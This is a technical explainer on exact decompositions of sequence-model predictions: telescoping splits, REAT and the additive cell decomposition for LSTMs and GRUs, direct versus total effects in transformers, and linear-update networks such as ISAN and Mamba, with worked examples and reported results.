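# Exact stepwise decompositions of sequence model outputs and where they break

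## What an exact decomposition is

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in text piece by piece and produces a prediction, such as a sentiment label or the next word. Attribution methods divide a single prediction among its contributors, such as the input words or the network's layers. Some of these methods give an exact decomposition, meaning the shares add up exactly to the predicted number. Researchers have worked out exact decompositions for recurrent networks, which were standard for language in the mid-2010s, and for the transformers that largely replaced them.

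In *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran three recurrent sentiment classifiers on the film review "The fight scenes are fun but it grows tedious". A GRU classified it as positive with 51.6% confidence, an LSTM classified it as positive with 96.2%, and a bidirectional GRU, which reads the text in both directions, classified it as negative with 62.7%. These percentages don't show how much each of the nine words contributed. A score of 51.6% could come from nine words that hardly mattered, or from large contributions by "fun" and "tedious" that cancelled out.

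### Logits, contributions and baselines

Text enters a model as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a vector for each one, its embedding $x_t$. A recurrent classifier then updates a hidden state $h_t$, the vector in which it stores what it has computed up to step $t$. After the last step $T$ it multiplies the hidden state by a row of weights for each class $c$, which gives a raw score, the logit $z_c = W_c h_T$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

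$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. With two classes, the positive logit minus the negative one equals $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ is the positive probability, so the difference can be computed from $p$ alone. For the review, this difference is about 0.06 for the GRU, 3.23 for the LSTM and −0.52 for the bidirectional GRU. For each model, the contributions of the nine words must add up to this difference. Most methods divide logits rather than probabilities, because the softmax is nonlinear and makes probabilities harder to divide.

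A contribution is the share of an output that a method assigns to one word, step, layer or component. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define contributions relative to a baseline, an input $x'$ that stands for "nothing there". Their reasoning is that people who blame a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For images they suggest a black picture, for text a vector of zeros in place of the embedding. If $a_i$ is the contribution of input $i$ to the output $F$, completeness is the property that

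$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

Methods that use no explicit baseline also count as complete if their shares add up to $F(x)$ itself, with or without a bias term that belongs to no input. An exact decomposition is a split that satisfies completeness up to rounding error. "Exact" describes only the sum, so the individual shares may not be meaningful.

There are still decent reasons to want completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a share, so a contribution of 0.8 accounts for 0.8 units of the total. Sundararajan and colleagues call it a sanity check, most useful when people use the model's score as a number, such as to set insurance premiums.

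### How recurrent networks update their state

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) keeps two vectors, a cell state $c_t$ that acts as memory and the hidden state $h_t$. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, start both vectors at zero. Each step begins with four weighted sums of the current word and the previous hidden state, one for each $k$ in $\{i, f, o, g\}$:

$$q_t^{k} = b_k + V_k h_{t-1} + W_k x_t$$

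Three of the sums become gates and the fourth becomes candidate content:

$$i_t = \sigma(q_t^{i}),\quad f_t = \sigma(q_t^{f}),\quad o_t = \sigma(q_t^{o}),\quad g_t = \tanh(q_t^{g})$$

The new cell state and hidden state follow from these:

$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $g_t$ holds candidate new content. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of $g_t$ enters the memory, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. Every gate depends on the current word and, through $h_{t-1}$, on all earlier words.

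The GRU (gated recurrent unit), which *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced, gets by with one state vector and two gates. In the form that Du and colleagues use:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(b_r + V_r h_{t-1} + W_r x_t)\\
u_t &= \sigma(b_u + V_u h_{t-1} + W_u x_t)\\
g_t &= \tanh(b_g + r_t \odot V_g h_{t-1} + W_g x_t)\\
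h_t &= (1-u_t) \odot g_t + u_t \odot h_{t-1}
\end{aligned}$$

When the reset gate $r_t$ is near 0, the candidate $g_t$ depends only on the current word. When the update gate $u_t$ is near 1, the previous state carries over almost unchanged.

Recurrence is less outdated than it seemed a few years ago. According to *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026), modern language models increasingly mix recurrent layers, which process long texts efficiently, with occasional transformer-style full-attention layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines twelve public checkpoints of such hybrid models, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families, with up to 397 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 uses three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer. Like LSTMs, the recurrent layers in these models carry a fixed-size state from one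 step to the next.

### How a transformer builds its output

A pure transformer passes no state from word to word. Each position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In the scheme that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out, layer $l$ changes the vector at position $i$ in two steps:

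$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde{x}_i^{\,l} &= x_i^{\,l-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}\big(x_1^{\,l-1},\dots,x_i^{\,l-1}\big)\\
x_i^{\,l} &= \tilde{x}_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\,l}\big)
\end{aligned}$$

An attention head brings information from other positions into position $i$. Its output there is a weighted sum $\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij} M x_j$, where $M$ is a learned matrix and the attention weights $A_{ij}$ come from a softmax over scores for how well position $j$ matches the query from position $i$. The MLP (or feed-forward) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

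Modern models also normalise the vector before each of these blocks and once more before the final readout. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, then rescales and shifts by learned vectors:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z-\mu}{s}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, skips the centring and divides by the root mean square. The logit of a candidate next token $w$ is then the dot product of the normalised final vector with a learned direction for that token, $z_w = \mathrm{Norm}(x_n^L)\cdot d_w$, where $n$ is the last position and $L$ the last layer.

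*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to how linear this structure is. The residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added, and the heads within a layer add their outputs independently of one another. The token embedding, each attention head and each MLP layer are components, meaning that each adds one vector to the sum. The attention weights and the normalisation scale make a clean split difficult because both depend on the input. Many methods freeze them, which means treating each as a constant at the value it took. With $A_{ij}$ frozen, a head is linear in the vectors it draws on, and with $s$ frozen, the normalisation is linear up to a constant. Freezing leaves out any influence an input had through setting those values.

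### Linear models split themselves, others do not

Decomposing the output of a linear model $F(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ involves almost no choices. The contribution of input $i$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'_i$ is its baseline value, or simply coefficient times value if the baseline is zero. Practitioners have long inspected these products to debug predictions. The contributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, and moving $x_i$ back to its baseline lowers the output by exactly its contribution, regardless of the other inputs' values.

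Now take a product, for instance one entry of the LSTM's $i_t \odot g_t$, with an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0.8. The product is 0.4. Starting from zero for both, raise the gate first and nothing happens; raise the candidate next and the output jumps by 0.4, so the candidate gets everything. In the other order the gate gets everything. Half each adds up to 0.4 as well. For a general baseline the algebra shows where the trouble sits:

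$$ig - i'g' = (i-i')\,g' + i'\,(g-g') + (i-i')(g-g')$$

The first term on the right belongs to the gate and the second to the candidate. The third exists only because both changed, so it is an interaction, a part of the output that depends jointly on two or more inputs. With a zero baseline, the entire 0.4 is interaction. Murdoch and colleagues base their method, contextual decomposition, on expanding the LSTM's gates into such cross-terms and sorting them by origin.

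Saturating functions, which flatten out once the input is large enough, cause problems even with a single input. Sundararajan and colleagues use $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$, but its gradient at $x=2$ is zero. A method that multiplies the gradient by the input therefore gives $x$ no credit, although $x$ alone produced the change. The fix is easy with one input, which must receive the whole difference. With two inputs, as in $\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$, the shares again depend on the order in which the inputs are added. If $y_1 = y_2 = 2$, then $\tanh(2) \approx 0.964$ and $\tanh(4) \approx 0.999$, so the first input gets 0.964 and the second gets 0.035, although the two are identical. Murdoch and colleagues average over all orders because the terms inside an LSTM gate have no natural order.

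Averaging is a choice, and other rules are just as complete. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two rules on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(1,3)$. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from baseline to input. It assigns the whole increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along that line. The Shapley–Shubik rule averages over every order of switching the inputs on and assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

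### The telescoping identity

A great many exact decompositions rest on one line of algebra. For any numbers or vectors $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_T$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (v_t - v_{t-1}) = v_T - v_0.$$

In a sum of successive differences, every value between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and only the first and last remain. Such a sum is called a telescoping sum.

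With $v_t = W_c h_t$, the identity splits a recurrent classifier's logit into one term per word, $W_c(h_t - h_{t-1})$. Du and colleagues start from this version and then refine it. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) feeds the residual stream after successive layers directly into the model's final readout and takes differences between the resulting probabilities. *TPA* (2025) uses more closely spaced points, one after each attention block and one after each MLP layer. Integrated gradients relies on the continuous counterpart of the identity, the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the gradient along a path integrates to the difference between the function's values at the endpoints.

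The intermediate values cancel regardless of where they came from. Suppose a logit starts at 0, passes through 0.4 and −0.1, and ends at 0.06. The shares are 0.4, −0.5 and 0.16, which sum to 0.06. If we replace the two middle values with arbitrary ones, say 7 and −3, the shares become 7, −10 and 3.06, which still sum to 0.06. Passing a completeness check therefore confirms a telescoping method's subtraction and its two endpoints, but gives no evidence that the intermediate values track anything the model relies on.

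### Direct and total effect

The usual way to find out what a model relies on is to change something and see what happens. Such an experiment can measure either a total effect or a direct effect, two terms from causal inference. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates them with a classic case about a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. The pill's total effect is the change in the thrombosis rate when women take it, through both routes. Its direct effect is the change it causes when everything else, including pregnancy, is held fixed.

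McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, carry the distinction over to language models. Write $Y$ for the output, $z$ for the vector that a component normally produces on this input, and $z'$ for a replacement. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(\text{set } z',\ \text{recompute everything after it}) - Y\\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(\text{set } z',\ \text{keep everything else at its original value}) - Y
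\end{aligned}$$

The replacement can be a vector of zeros, an average over many inputs, or the component's output on another prompt, and the result may depend on which one is used. The direct effect of a transformer component is the effect of removing its vector only at the final readout. With the normalisation scale frozen, the logit is a plain sum at that point, so the removal subtracts only the component's share. The total effect of an input token is likewise found by replacing the token and rerunning the model.

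Pearl also warns that in nonlinear systems, a direct effect depends on the level at which the other variables are held. He imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at zero, its untreated level, but it does have one if aspirin is held at a full dose. This dependence is the same kind of interaction as the interaction term in the product.

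A component's direct and total effects can differ greatly. McGrath and colleagues give a toy model, $y = x + f(x)$ with $f(x) = -x$, in which a later part cancels whatever an earlier part wrote. For $x = 5$ the exact decomposition is $5 + (-5) = 0$. The share of $x$ is 5, and removing $x$ while holding $f$ at −5 lowers $y$ by the same amount. If $f$ is recomputed, removing $x$ leaves $y$ at 0. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a milder case, in which an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later parts of the network make up the other 0.3.

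Total effects generally do not add up to the output. Removing either factor of the product $0.5 \times 0.8$ eliminates the whole 0.4, so the two total effects sum to 0.8, twice the output. According to Nguyen, a layer-by-layer split can report total effects or sum to the change in probability, but not both, and *IG-Lens* does the second. He advises readers who want total effects to use direct logit attribution, which projects each component's output onto the target token's direction. That advice seems mistaken, because by McGrath and colleagues' derivation, direct logit attribution measures the direct effect. Like *IG-Lens*, it ignores what later layers do with a component's output.

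There are two ways to test an attribution. We can add up the shares to check that they equal the model's output, and we can experiment on the model to check that they predict what happens when someone changes a word or removes a component. In a linear model, an attribution that passes one test also passes the other, but in an LSTM or a transformer the shares can sum exactly to the output and still be badly wrong about the effect of a change.

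### What a method can split over

The same output can be divided in several ways, depending on what receives the shares. Du and colleagues' method, REAT, divides a class logit among the time steps of a recurrent network. *DePass* (2025) divides a transformer's logit among the input tokens. It splits every hidden state into one piece per token and carries the pieces through all the layers. Direct logit attribution divides the logit among the transformer's components, and *IG-Lens* divides a probability among layers.

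Time steps are easy to confuse with input tokens because a recurrent network reads the ninth word at step 9. But the change in hidden state at step 9 also depends on all the earlier words, because they affect the gates. When the LSTM reaches "tedious", the size of the update depends partly on "fun" and "but". A method that splits the output over time steps attributes the whole update to "tedious".

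## Crediting each word with the change in a recurrent network's state

The simplest way to divide a recurrent network's prediction among the input words is the telescoping split from the previous section. It credits each word with $W_c(h_t - h_{t-1})$, the change in the hidden state when the network reads that word, multiplied by the output weights $W_c$. Because $h_0 = 0$, these shares sum to the full logit.

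The forward pass already computes every $h_t$, so this split needs only a few more subtractions and no gradients. Du and colleagues use it as a baseline for REAT and call it NaiveREAT.

The last word's share is also its total effect on the logit. Deleting that word leaves a left-to-right network in the state $h_{T-1}$, so the logit drops by exactly $W_c(h_T - h_{T-1})$. The same holds for a closing phrase of any length. An earlier word's share may differ from the effect of deleting it, because the deletion changes everything the network computes afterwards.

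LSTMs add a complication. Their hidden state is $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$, so it can change because the memory changed or merely because the output gate opened. Suppose one entry of the memory stays at 1 while the output gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The hidden state then rises from about 0.08 to 0.69, and the current word gets 0.61 for evidence that earlier words had stored. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, avoid this by applying the final output gate $o_T$ at every step and taking differences of the squashed memory only:

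$$W_c\big(o_T \odot (\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(c_{t-1}))\big)$$

They present the exponentials of these shares, which multiply to $\exp(z_c)$, the numerator of the softmax, so a factor of 1 means no contribution. The sum of the shares is still exact, but it treats the output gate $o_T$ as a constant, although the network computes $o_T$ from the last word and everything before it. The shares therefore leave out any influence the words had through the output gate.

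### What the forget gate does to a difference

In the review from the previous section, "The fight scenes are fun but it grows tedious", an LSTM might store positive evidence at "fun" and then clear most of it at "but" through its forget gate. Scoring each word by the change in the cell state gives "fun" credit for all the evidence stored at that step, including the part that never reaches the classifier, and gives "but" a negative score for the clearing. Murdoch and Szlam found that scores of this kind often produced false positives, which are high scores for words that had little to do with the answer.

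Their remedy is to unroll the memory. Substituting $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$ into itself until nothing is left but $c_0 = 0$ gives

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t, \qquad e_t = f_T \odot \cdots \odot f_{t+1} \odot i_t \odot g_t.$$

Each $e_t$ is what the LSTM wrote at step $t$, scaled down by every forget gate that came later. The classifier reads the memory through a tanh, so Murdoch and Szlam add up the $e_t$ in reading order and take differences of the squashed partial sums:

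$$W_c\Big(o_T \odot \Big[\tanh\Big(\sum_{k\le t} e_k\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{k<t} e_k\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

This is called the additive cell decomposition. A word whose content the network later erased completely now gets no credit. The tanh makes credit depend on order again, as in the previous section, where the first of two identical inputs received almost all the credit. Averaging over orders is one way to avoid this.

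Murdoch and Szlam compare the two sets of scores on a question about who starred in the film *West Is West*. The scores based on differences in the cell state varied widely from word to word across the Wikipedia sentence. The additive version gave the vast majority of words the neutral value of 1 and picked out "it stars" and the actor's name, Aqib Khan.

### REAT weights each update by the gates that follow

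Du and colleagues object to plain differences for the same reason, and they generalise the remedy. They assume that a network updates its state by the rule

$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde h_t,$$

where $a_t$, with entries between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old state that survives and $\tilde h_t$ is the new evidence. Unrolling the rule and writing $\tilde h_t$ as $h_t - a_t \odot h_{t-1}$ gives the REAT decomposition:

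$$z_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} W_c\big[(h_t - a_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot a_{t+1} \odot \cdots \odot a_T\big]$$

The GRU follows this rule exactly, with its update gate $u_t$ as $a_t$ and $(1-u_t)\odot g_t$ as the new evidence. It has no tanh between the state and the classifier, so it also avoids the order problem. For a bidirectional GRU, Du and colleagues decompose the forward and backward states separately and add each word's two contributions.

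The LSTM follows the rule only approximately, because the forget gate acts on the cell state and the classifier reads the hidden state. Du and colleagues bridge the gap by dropping the tanh, which lets them treat $c_t$ as $h_t / o_t$ and leads to

$$a_t = \frac{f_t \odot o_t}{o_{t-1}}.$$

The factor $a_t$ is no longer limited to values between 0 and 1. If the output gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the forget gate is at 0.9, $a_t$ is 8.1. The term treated as new evidence, $o_t \odot (\tanh(c_t) - f_t \odot \tanh(c_{t-1}))$, can also be nonzero when the current word writes nothing to memory. Suppose the memory is 2, the forget gate is 0.5 and the input gate is closed. The memory falls to 1, and the word is still credited with $\tanh(1) - 0.5\tanh(2) \approx 0.28$, times the output gate. Murdoch and Szlam's additive version gives such a word exactly zero.

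REAT also scores phrases. For the words from $q$ to $r$, the score is

$$W_c\big[(h_r - a_q \odot \cdots \odot a_r \odot h_{q-1}) \odot a_{r+1} \odot \cdots \odot a_T\big].$$

REAT's word scores telescope within a phrase as they do over the whole text, so a phrase's score is always the sum of its word scores. Du and colleagues present phrase scores as an advantage over methods that score single words, and motivate them with combinations such as "not dislike", where one word reverses the other. But any effect of negation that REAT captures must already be in the score of a single word. In one of their examples, "does" has a negative score and "does n't serve up" a strongly positive one, because the scores of the other three words together outweigh that of "does".

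### Any gates give the same total

REAT's shares sum to the logit for the LSTM too, even though the rule behind them does not hold there. In fact the sum comes out right for any choice of $a_t$. To see why, write $P_t = a_{t+1} \odot \cdots \odot a_T$ for the product of all the gates after step $t$, with $P_T$ a vector of ones. Then $a_t \odot P_t = P_{t-1}$, and the term for step $t$ becomes

$$(h_t - a_t \odot h_{t-1}) \odot P_t = P_t \odot h_t - P_{t-1} \odot h_{t-1}.$$

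This is a difference of successive values of $P_t \odot h_t$, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(P_t \odot h_t - P_{t-1} \odot h_{t-1}\big) = P_T \odot h_T - P_0 \odot h_0 = h_T$$

The proof uses only two facts about the network, that $h_0$ is zero and that $h_T$ is the final state. The shares therefore add up to the logit whether the vectors $a_t$ come from the update gate, a random number generator or a different review. REAT reduces to plain differences if every $a_t$ is 1, and gives the last word the whole logit if every $a_t$ is 0. Checking the sum would not reveal that a programmer had loaded the gates of the wrong model.

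We therefore can't use completeness to decide which gates are right. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, make the same criticism of Murdoch and Szlam's decomposition, calling it "exact, but not unique". The argument for the true gates has to come from how the network works or from experiments on it.

### A three-word example

Suppose a network's state is a single number that follows $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + n_t$, where the gate $a_t$ and the new content $n_t$ depend only on the current word. The contents of the three words are 2, 0 and 1. The second word's gate, $a_2 = 0.1$, removes nine tenths of the previous state, and the third word's gate, $a_3 = 1$, keeps all of it. The state goes from 2 to 0.2 to 1.2, and the output is the final state.

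| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State differences | 2 | −1.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Weighting by the true gates | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Weighting by made-up gates (0.7 and 0.4) | 0.56 | −0.48 | 1.12 | 1.2 |
| Drop in output when the word is deleted | 0.2 | −1.8 | 1 | −0.6 |

The last row comes from deleting each word in turn and rerunning the network on the other two. Without word 1, the output falls by 0.2 to 1. Without word 2, nothing erases the 2 that word 1 added to the state, so the output rises to 3. Without word 3, the output falls to 0.2.

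The difference method and gate weighting both match the deletion effect of word 3. For word 1, only gate weighting matches. The difference method credits word 1 with 2, which is the false positive that Murdoch and Szlam describe, since almost none of that word's content survives. For word 2, only the difference method matches. Gate weighting gives word 2 a share of zero because it added no content, although deleting it changes the output more than deleting any other word.

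The methods disagree only about the −1.8 of erased content. It is an interaction between the two words, because it exists only if word 1 writes something and word 2 erases it. Differences assign all of it to word 2, gate weighting assigns all of it to word 1, and deletion counts it twice, once for each word. The three deletion effects therefore sum to −0.6 rather than 1.2, so no complete split could match them all.

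This matters for words like "not" and "but", which largely affect the output by changing how the network processes other words. REAT can miss this effect when it occurs through the gates, and plain differences exaggerate the contributions of the words that "not" and "but" act on.

### Tests on trained networks

Murdoch and Szlam tested their scores by turning LSTMs into lists of rules. They trained LSTMs to classify sentiment in Yelp reviews and in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. They then collected runs of words whose factor exceeded 1.1 for some class, averaged each phrase's contribution to each class over all its occurrences, and ranked the phrases by the ratio between classes. The rule classifier returns the class of the first phrase on this list that occurs in the document. For WikiMovies, a set of over 100,000 questions about films with matching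 Wikipedia articles, the rules were patterns that end at a possible answer, such as "written by" followed by a name.

| Accuracy (%) | Yelp | SST | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from the additive cell decomposition | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Rules from cell-state differences | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |
| The LSTM itself | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |

Both decompositions beat gradients easily. The additive version leads the difference version by about five points on Yelp and WikiMovies but trails slightly on SST, though Murdoch and Szlam call it equal or better on both sentiment datasets. They attribute the larger gaps on Yelp to its longer reviews, which average 160 words and leave more room for false positives. On WikiMovies, the advantage comes mostly from a few kinds of question. On questions about a film's genre, the additive rules answered 65%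 correctly, against 42% for differences and 21% for gradients. On questions about which film an actor appeared in, all three scored 77% or 78%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the test is fairly loose. Averaging over occurrences favors scores that find phrases that usually signal a class, even if the scores are wrong for a particular text. Murdoch and Szlam give the example "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental", which the LSTM correctly classified as negative but the rules misclassified because they matched "gets the job done".

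The additive cell decomposition did less well in a later comparison by Murdoch and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, contextual decomposition, and used it as a baseline. It did reasonably well on single words. Its scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the coefficients of a logistic regression on SST and 0.56 on Yelp, where it was the highest of the five methods they tried. They then looked for SST reviews in which a phrase one third to two thirds the length of the review had the opposite sentiment to the whole. When they summed the word scores over these phrases, negative phrases scored higher than positive ones, and the method got 0 on a measure of separation that runs from 0 to 1.

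In the phrase "used to be my favorite", the additive decomposition failed to identify "favorite" as positive. A likely cause is the written content $g_t$, which can depend heavily on the preceding words. The LSTM has already read "used to be" when it reaches "favorite", so it may well write something negative at that step. The forget gates are unlikely to be the cause, since the additive decomposition accounts for them.

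Du and colleagues tested REAT on 142 SST texts with two parts joined by "but". They deleted whichever part had the higher score and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall means the higher-scoring part mattered more to the prediction.

| Average fall in probability | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Plain differences | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
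| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |

REAT ranked first on all three networks, though on the GRU it barely beat gradient times input. Du and colleagues suggest that plain differences give too much credit to the first part of these texts because they don't account for forgetting. The algebra supports this explanation. In a left-to-right network, the difference score of a closing part exactly equals the drop in the logit from deleting that part, so the errors must come from the opening part.

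The test offers only two parts to choose from, however, so it checks how a method ranks them and not the size of the share it gives each. In English, the clause after "but" tends to express the overall judgment, and weighting by gates between 0 and 1 shrinks the contributions of earlier words. None of the five comparison methods was a simple rule of always choosing the second part, so it is hard to tell how much of REAT's lead comes from favouring later words.

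Du and colleagues also checked whether the scores agree with human judgement. They collected sentences containing both a positive and a negative adjective, 78 from SST and 99 from Yelp, and counted how often the positive word got the higher score for the positive class. REAT's rate was between 84% and 93%. Plain differences beat it for the bidirectional GRU on SST (92.3% against 88.5%) and tied with it for the LSTM on Yelp. The largest gap was for the GRU on Yelp, where REAT scored 87.9% and differences 55.6%. The samples are so small that some of the other gaps are tiny, and REAT's lead over gradient times input for the GRU on SST is a single sentence. Agreement with a word list also isn't evidence about the network, which may have learned something odd. In the paper's debugging example, an LSTM was 99.97% confident that a sentence praising an actor as "terribly charismatic" was negative.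 REAT attributed the largest share of that prediction to "terribly", whereas a score that followed human judgement would have hidden the mistake.

### Recurrent networks with linear updates

A different response is to change the network until the split becomes easier to justify. Foerster and colleagues built the input switched affine network (ISAN), which reads text character by character and has no nonlinear function in its update at all:

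$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

Each character has its own matrix $W_x$ and its own vector $b_x$. Unrolling the update gives the logits for the next character as a bias plus one term per earlier step, and the term for step $s$ is

$$W_{\text{out}}\, W_{x_t} W_{x_{t-1}} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\, b_{x_s},$$

where $W_{\text{out}}$ is the readout matrix. The learned initial state contributes a similar term. This term depends on character $s$ and on the characters after it, but not on anything before it. In an LSTM or a GRU, by contrast, the content and gates at each step depend on the whole preceding text.

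Foerster and colleagues illustrate the split with the string "annual reve". The characters in "reve" alone favour "r" as the next letter, towards "reverse", but the contributions from "annual" shift the prediction to "n", towards "revenue". The shares match the effect of an actual deletion here because later terms don't depend on earlier text. If the state starts at zero, deleting the opening of a string removes exactly the opening's terms. Plain differences instead match the effect of deleting the end of a text.

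How to divide the credit is again ambiguous for characters in the middle of a string. The three-word example is a tiny ISAN with a one-by-one matrix for each word, and the ISAN split gives its words 0.2, 0 and 1. A character's term includes what later matrices do to its content, but the character gets no credit for what its own matrix does to the content of earlier characters. Having no nonlinear functions simplifies the arithmetic, but the characters still interact because their matrices multiply one another.

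Despite its simple design, the largest ISAN did about as well as an LSTM with the same parameter budget on Text8, a character-level dataset from Wikipedia. The ISAN reached 1.58 bits per character (lower is better) and the LSTM 1.59. Smaller ISANs did worse than LSTMs, as did ISANs on the larger Billion Word Benchmark, where the best one reached 1.36 and the LSTM 1.1. Switching matrices between characters is essential, since a linear network with the same matrix for every character reached only 3.1 on Text8.

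Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2017), in *Recurrent Additive Networks*, keep the gates of an LSTM but make the content linear. Their network updates its memory by

$$c_t = i_t \odot W x_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1},$$

so the memory is a weighted sum of the input vectors, and the weight on word $j$ is its input gate times all later forget gates. The gates still depend on the previous state and hence on earlier words. Fixing them gives an exact split of the memory over words, but omits what each word did by moving the gates.

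An LSTM doesn't allow even that much. Its memory unrolls into a weighted sum of content vectors $g_j$, as *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018) emphasises, but each $g_j$ is a nonlinear function of the current word and the previous state. Lee and colleagues found that language modelling hardly needs this extra nonlinearity. Their large network without it, but with a tanh applied to the memory before the readout, reached a perplexity of 78.5 on the Penn Treebank (lower is better), against 78.4 for an LSTM with 60% more recurrent parameters. Removing the tanh as well raised perplexity there to 83.2, but on the Billion Word Benchmark the version without the tanh reached 47.2, slightly better than the LSTM's 47.5.

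### Mamba

Mamba, a recurrent architecture that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, brought this kind of update to large language models. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unroll it in the same way. For one channel, meaning one entry of the input vectors, the layer computes

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

and starting from an empty state this becomes

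$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} C_t\, \bar A_t \cdots \bar A_{j+1}\, \bar B_j\, x_j.$$

Ali and colleagues call the coefficients on the $x_j$ "hidden attention" because they serve the same role as attention weights in a transformer. These coefficients correspond to REAT's gate products, and the sum of the $x_j$ weighted by them exactly equals the recurrence's output.

But almost everything in those coefficients depends on the input. The layer computes a step size $\Delta_t$, an input vector $B_t$ and an output vector $C_t$ from the vector at each position. The step size sets how much of the state the layer keeps, through $\bar A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, and how strongly the new input enters, through $\bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t$. Only $A$ and the weights that produce $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ stay fixed after training. Reading the sum as a split over tokens therefore requires freezing $\Delta_t$, $B_t$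 and $C_t$, much as transformer methods freeze attention weights.

Within a layer, none of these quantities depends on the previous state, so Mamba is closer to an ISAN than to an LSTM. But each position's vector contains information from earlier tokens as well as its own, because lower layers mix tokens together and a short convolution at the start of each Mamba layer blends every position with the few before it.

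Mamba's convolution prevents an exact split because SiLU, a smooth nonlinear function, follows it. The recurrence receives SiLU of a sum over several tokens, which doesn't separate into one part per token. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, apply SiLU to each token's part separately, which makes the split approximate. In a 48-layer model with 370 million parameters, the error per layer grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last. To eliminate the error, they had to remove the SiLU and train the model further. The altered model translated German to English about as well as the original, with a quality score of 83.3 against 83.4. Even the exact version treats the recurrence's coefficients as fixed, along with a later gate and, in Mamba-2, a normalisation scale.

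Pitorro and Treviso tested LaTIM on small models that repeat a string of 50 tokens, where each copied token should draw on its original. For Mamba-2, LaTIM's average precision in matching copies to originals was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for hidden attention. LaTIM also recovered word alignments in translation better than hidden attention when they chose the best layer for each method. The results were weaker when they carried the contributions through all layers to the logit. On one German–English test with a small Mamba model, LaTIM's alignment error was then 0.68, compared with 0.50 for MambaLRP, an older method that also freezes the input-dependent quantities. So good token scores inside a layer don't guarantee good ones for the output. Both tests assume that the model uses the tokens a person would expect.

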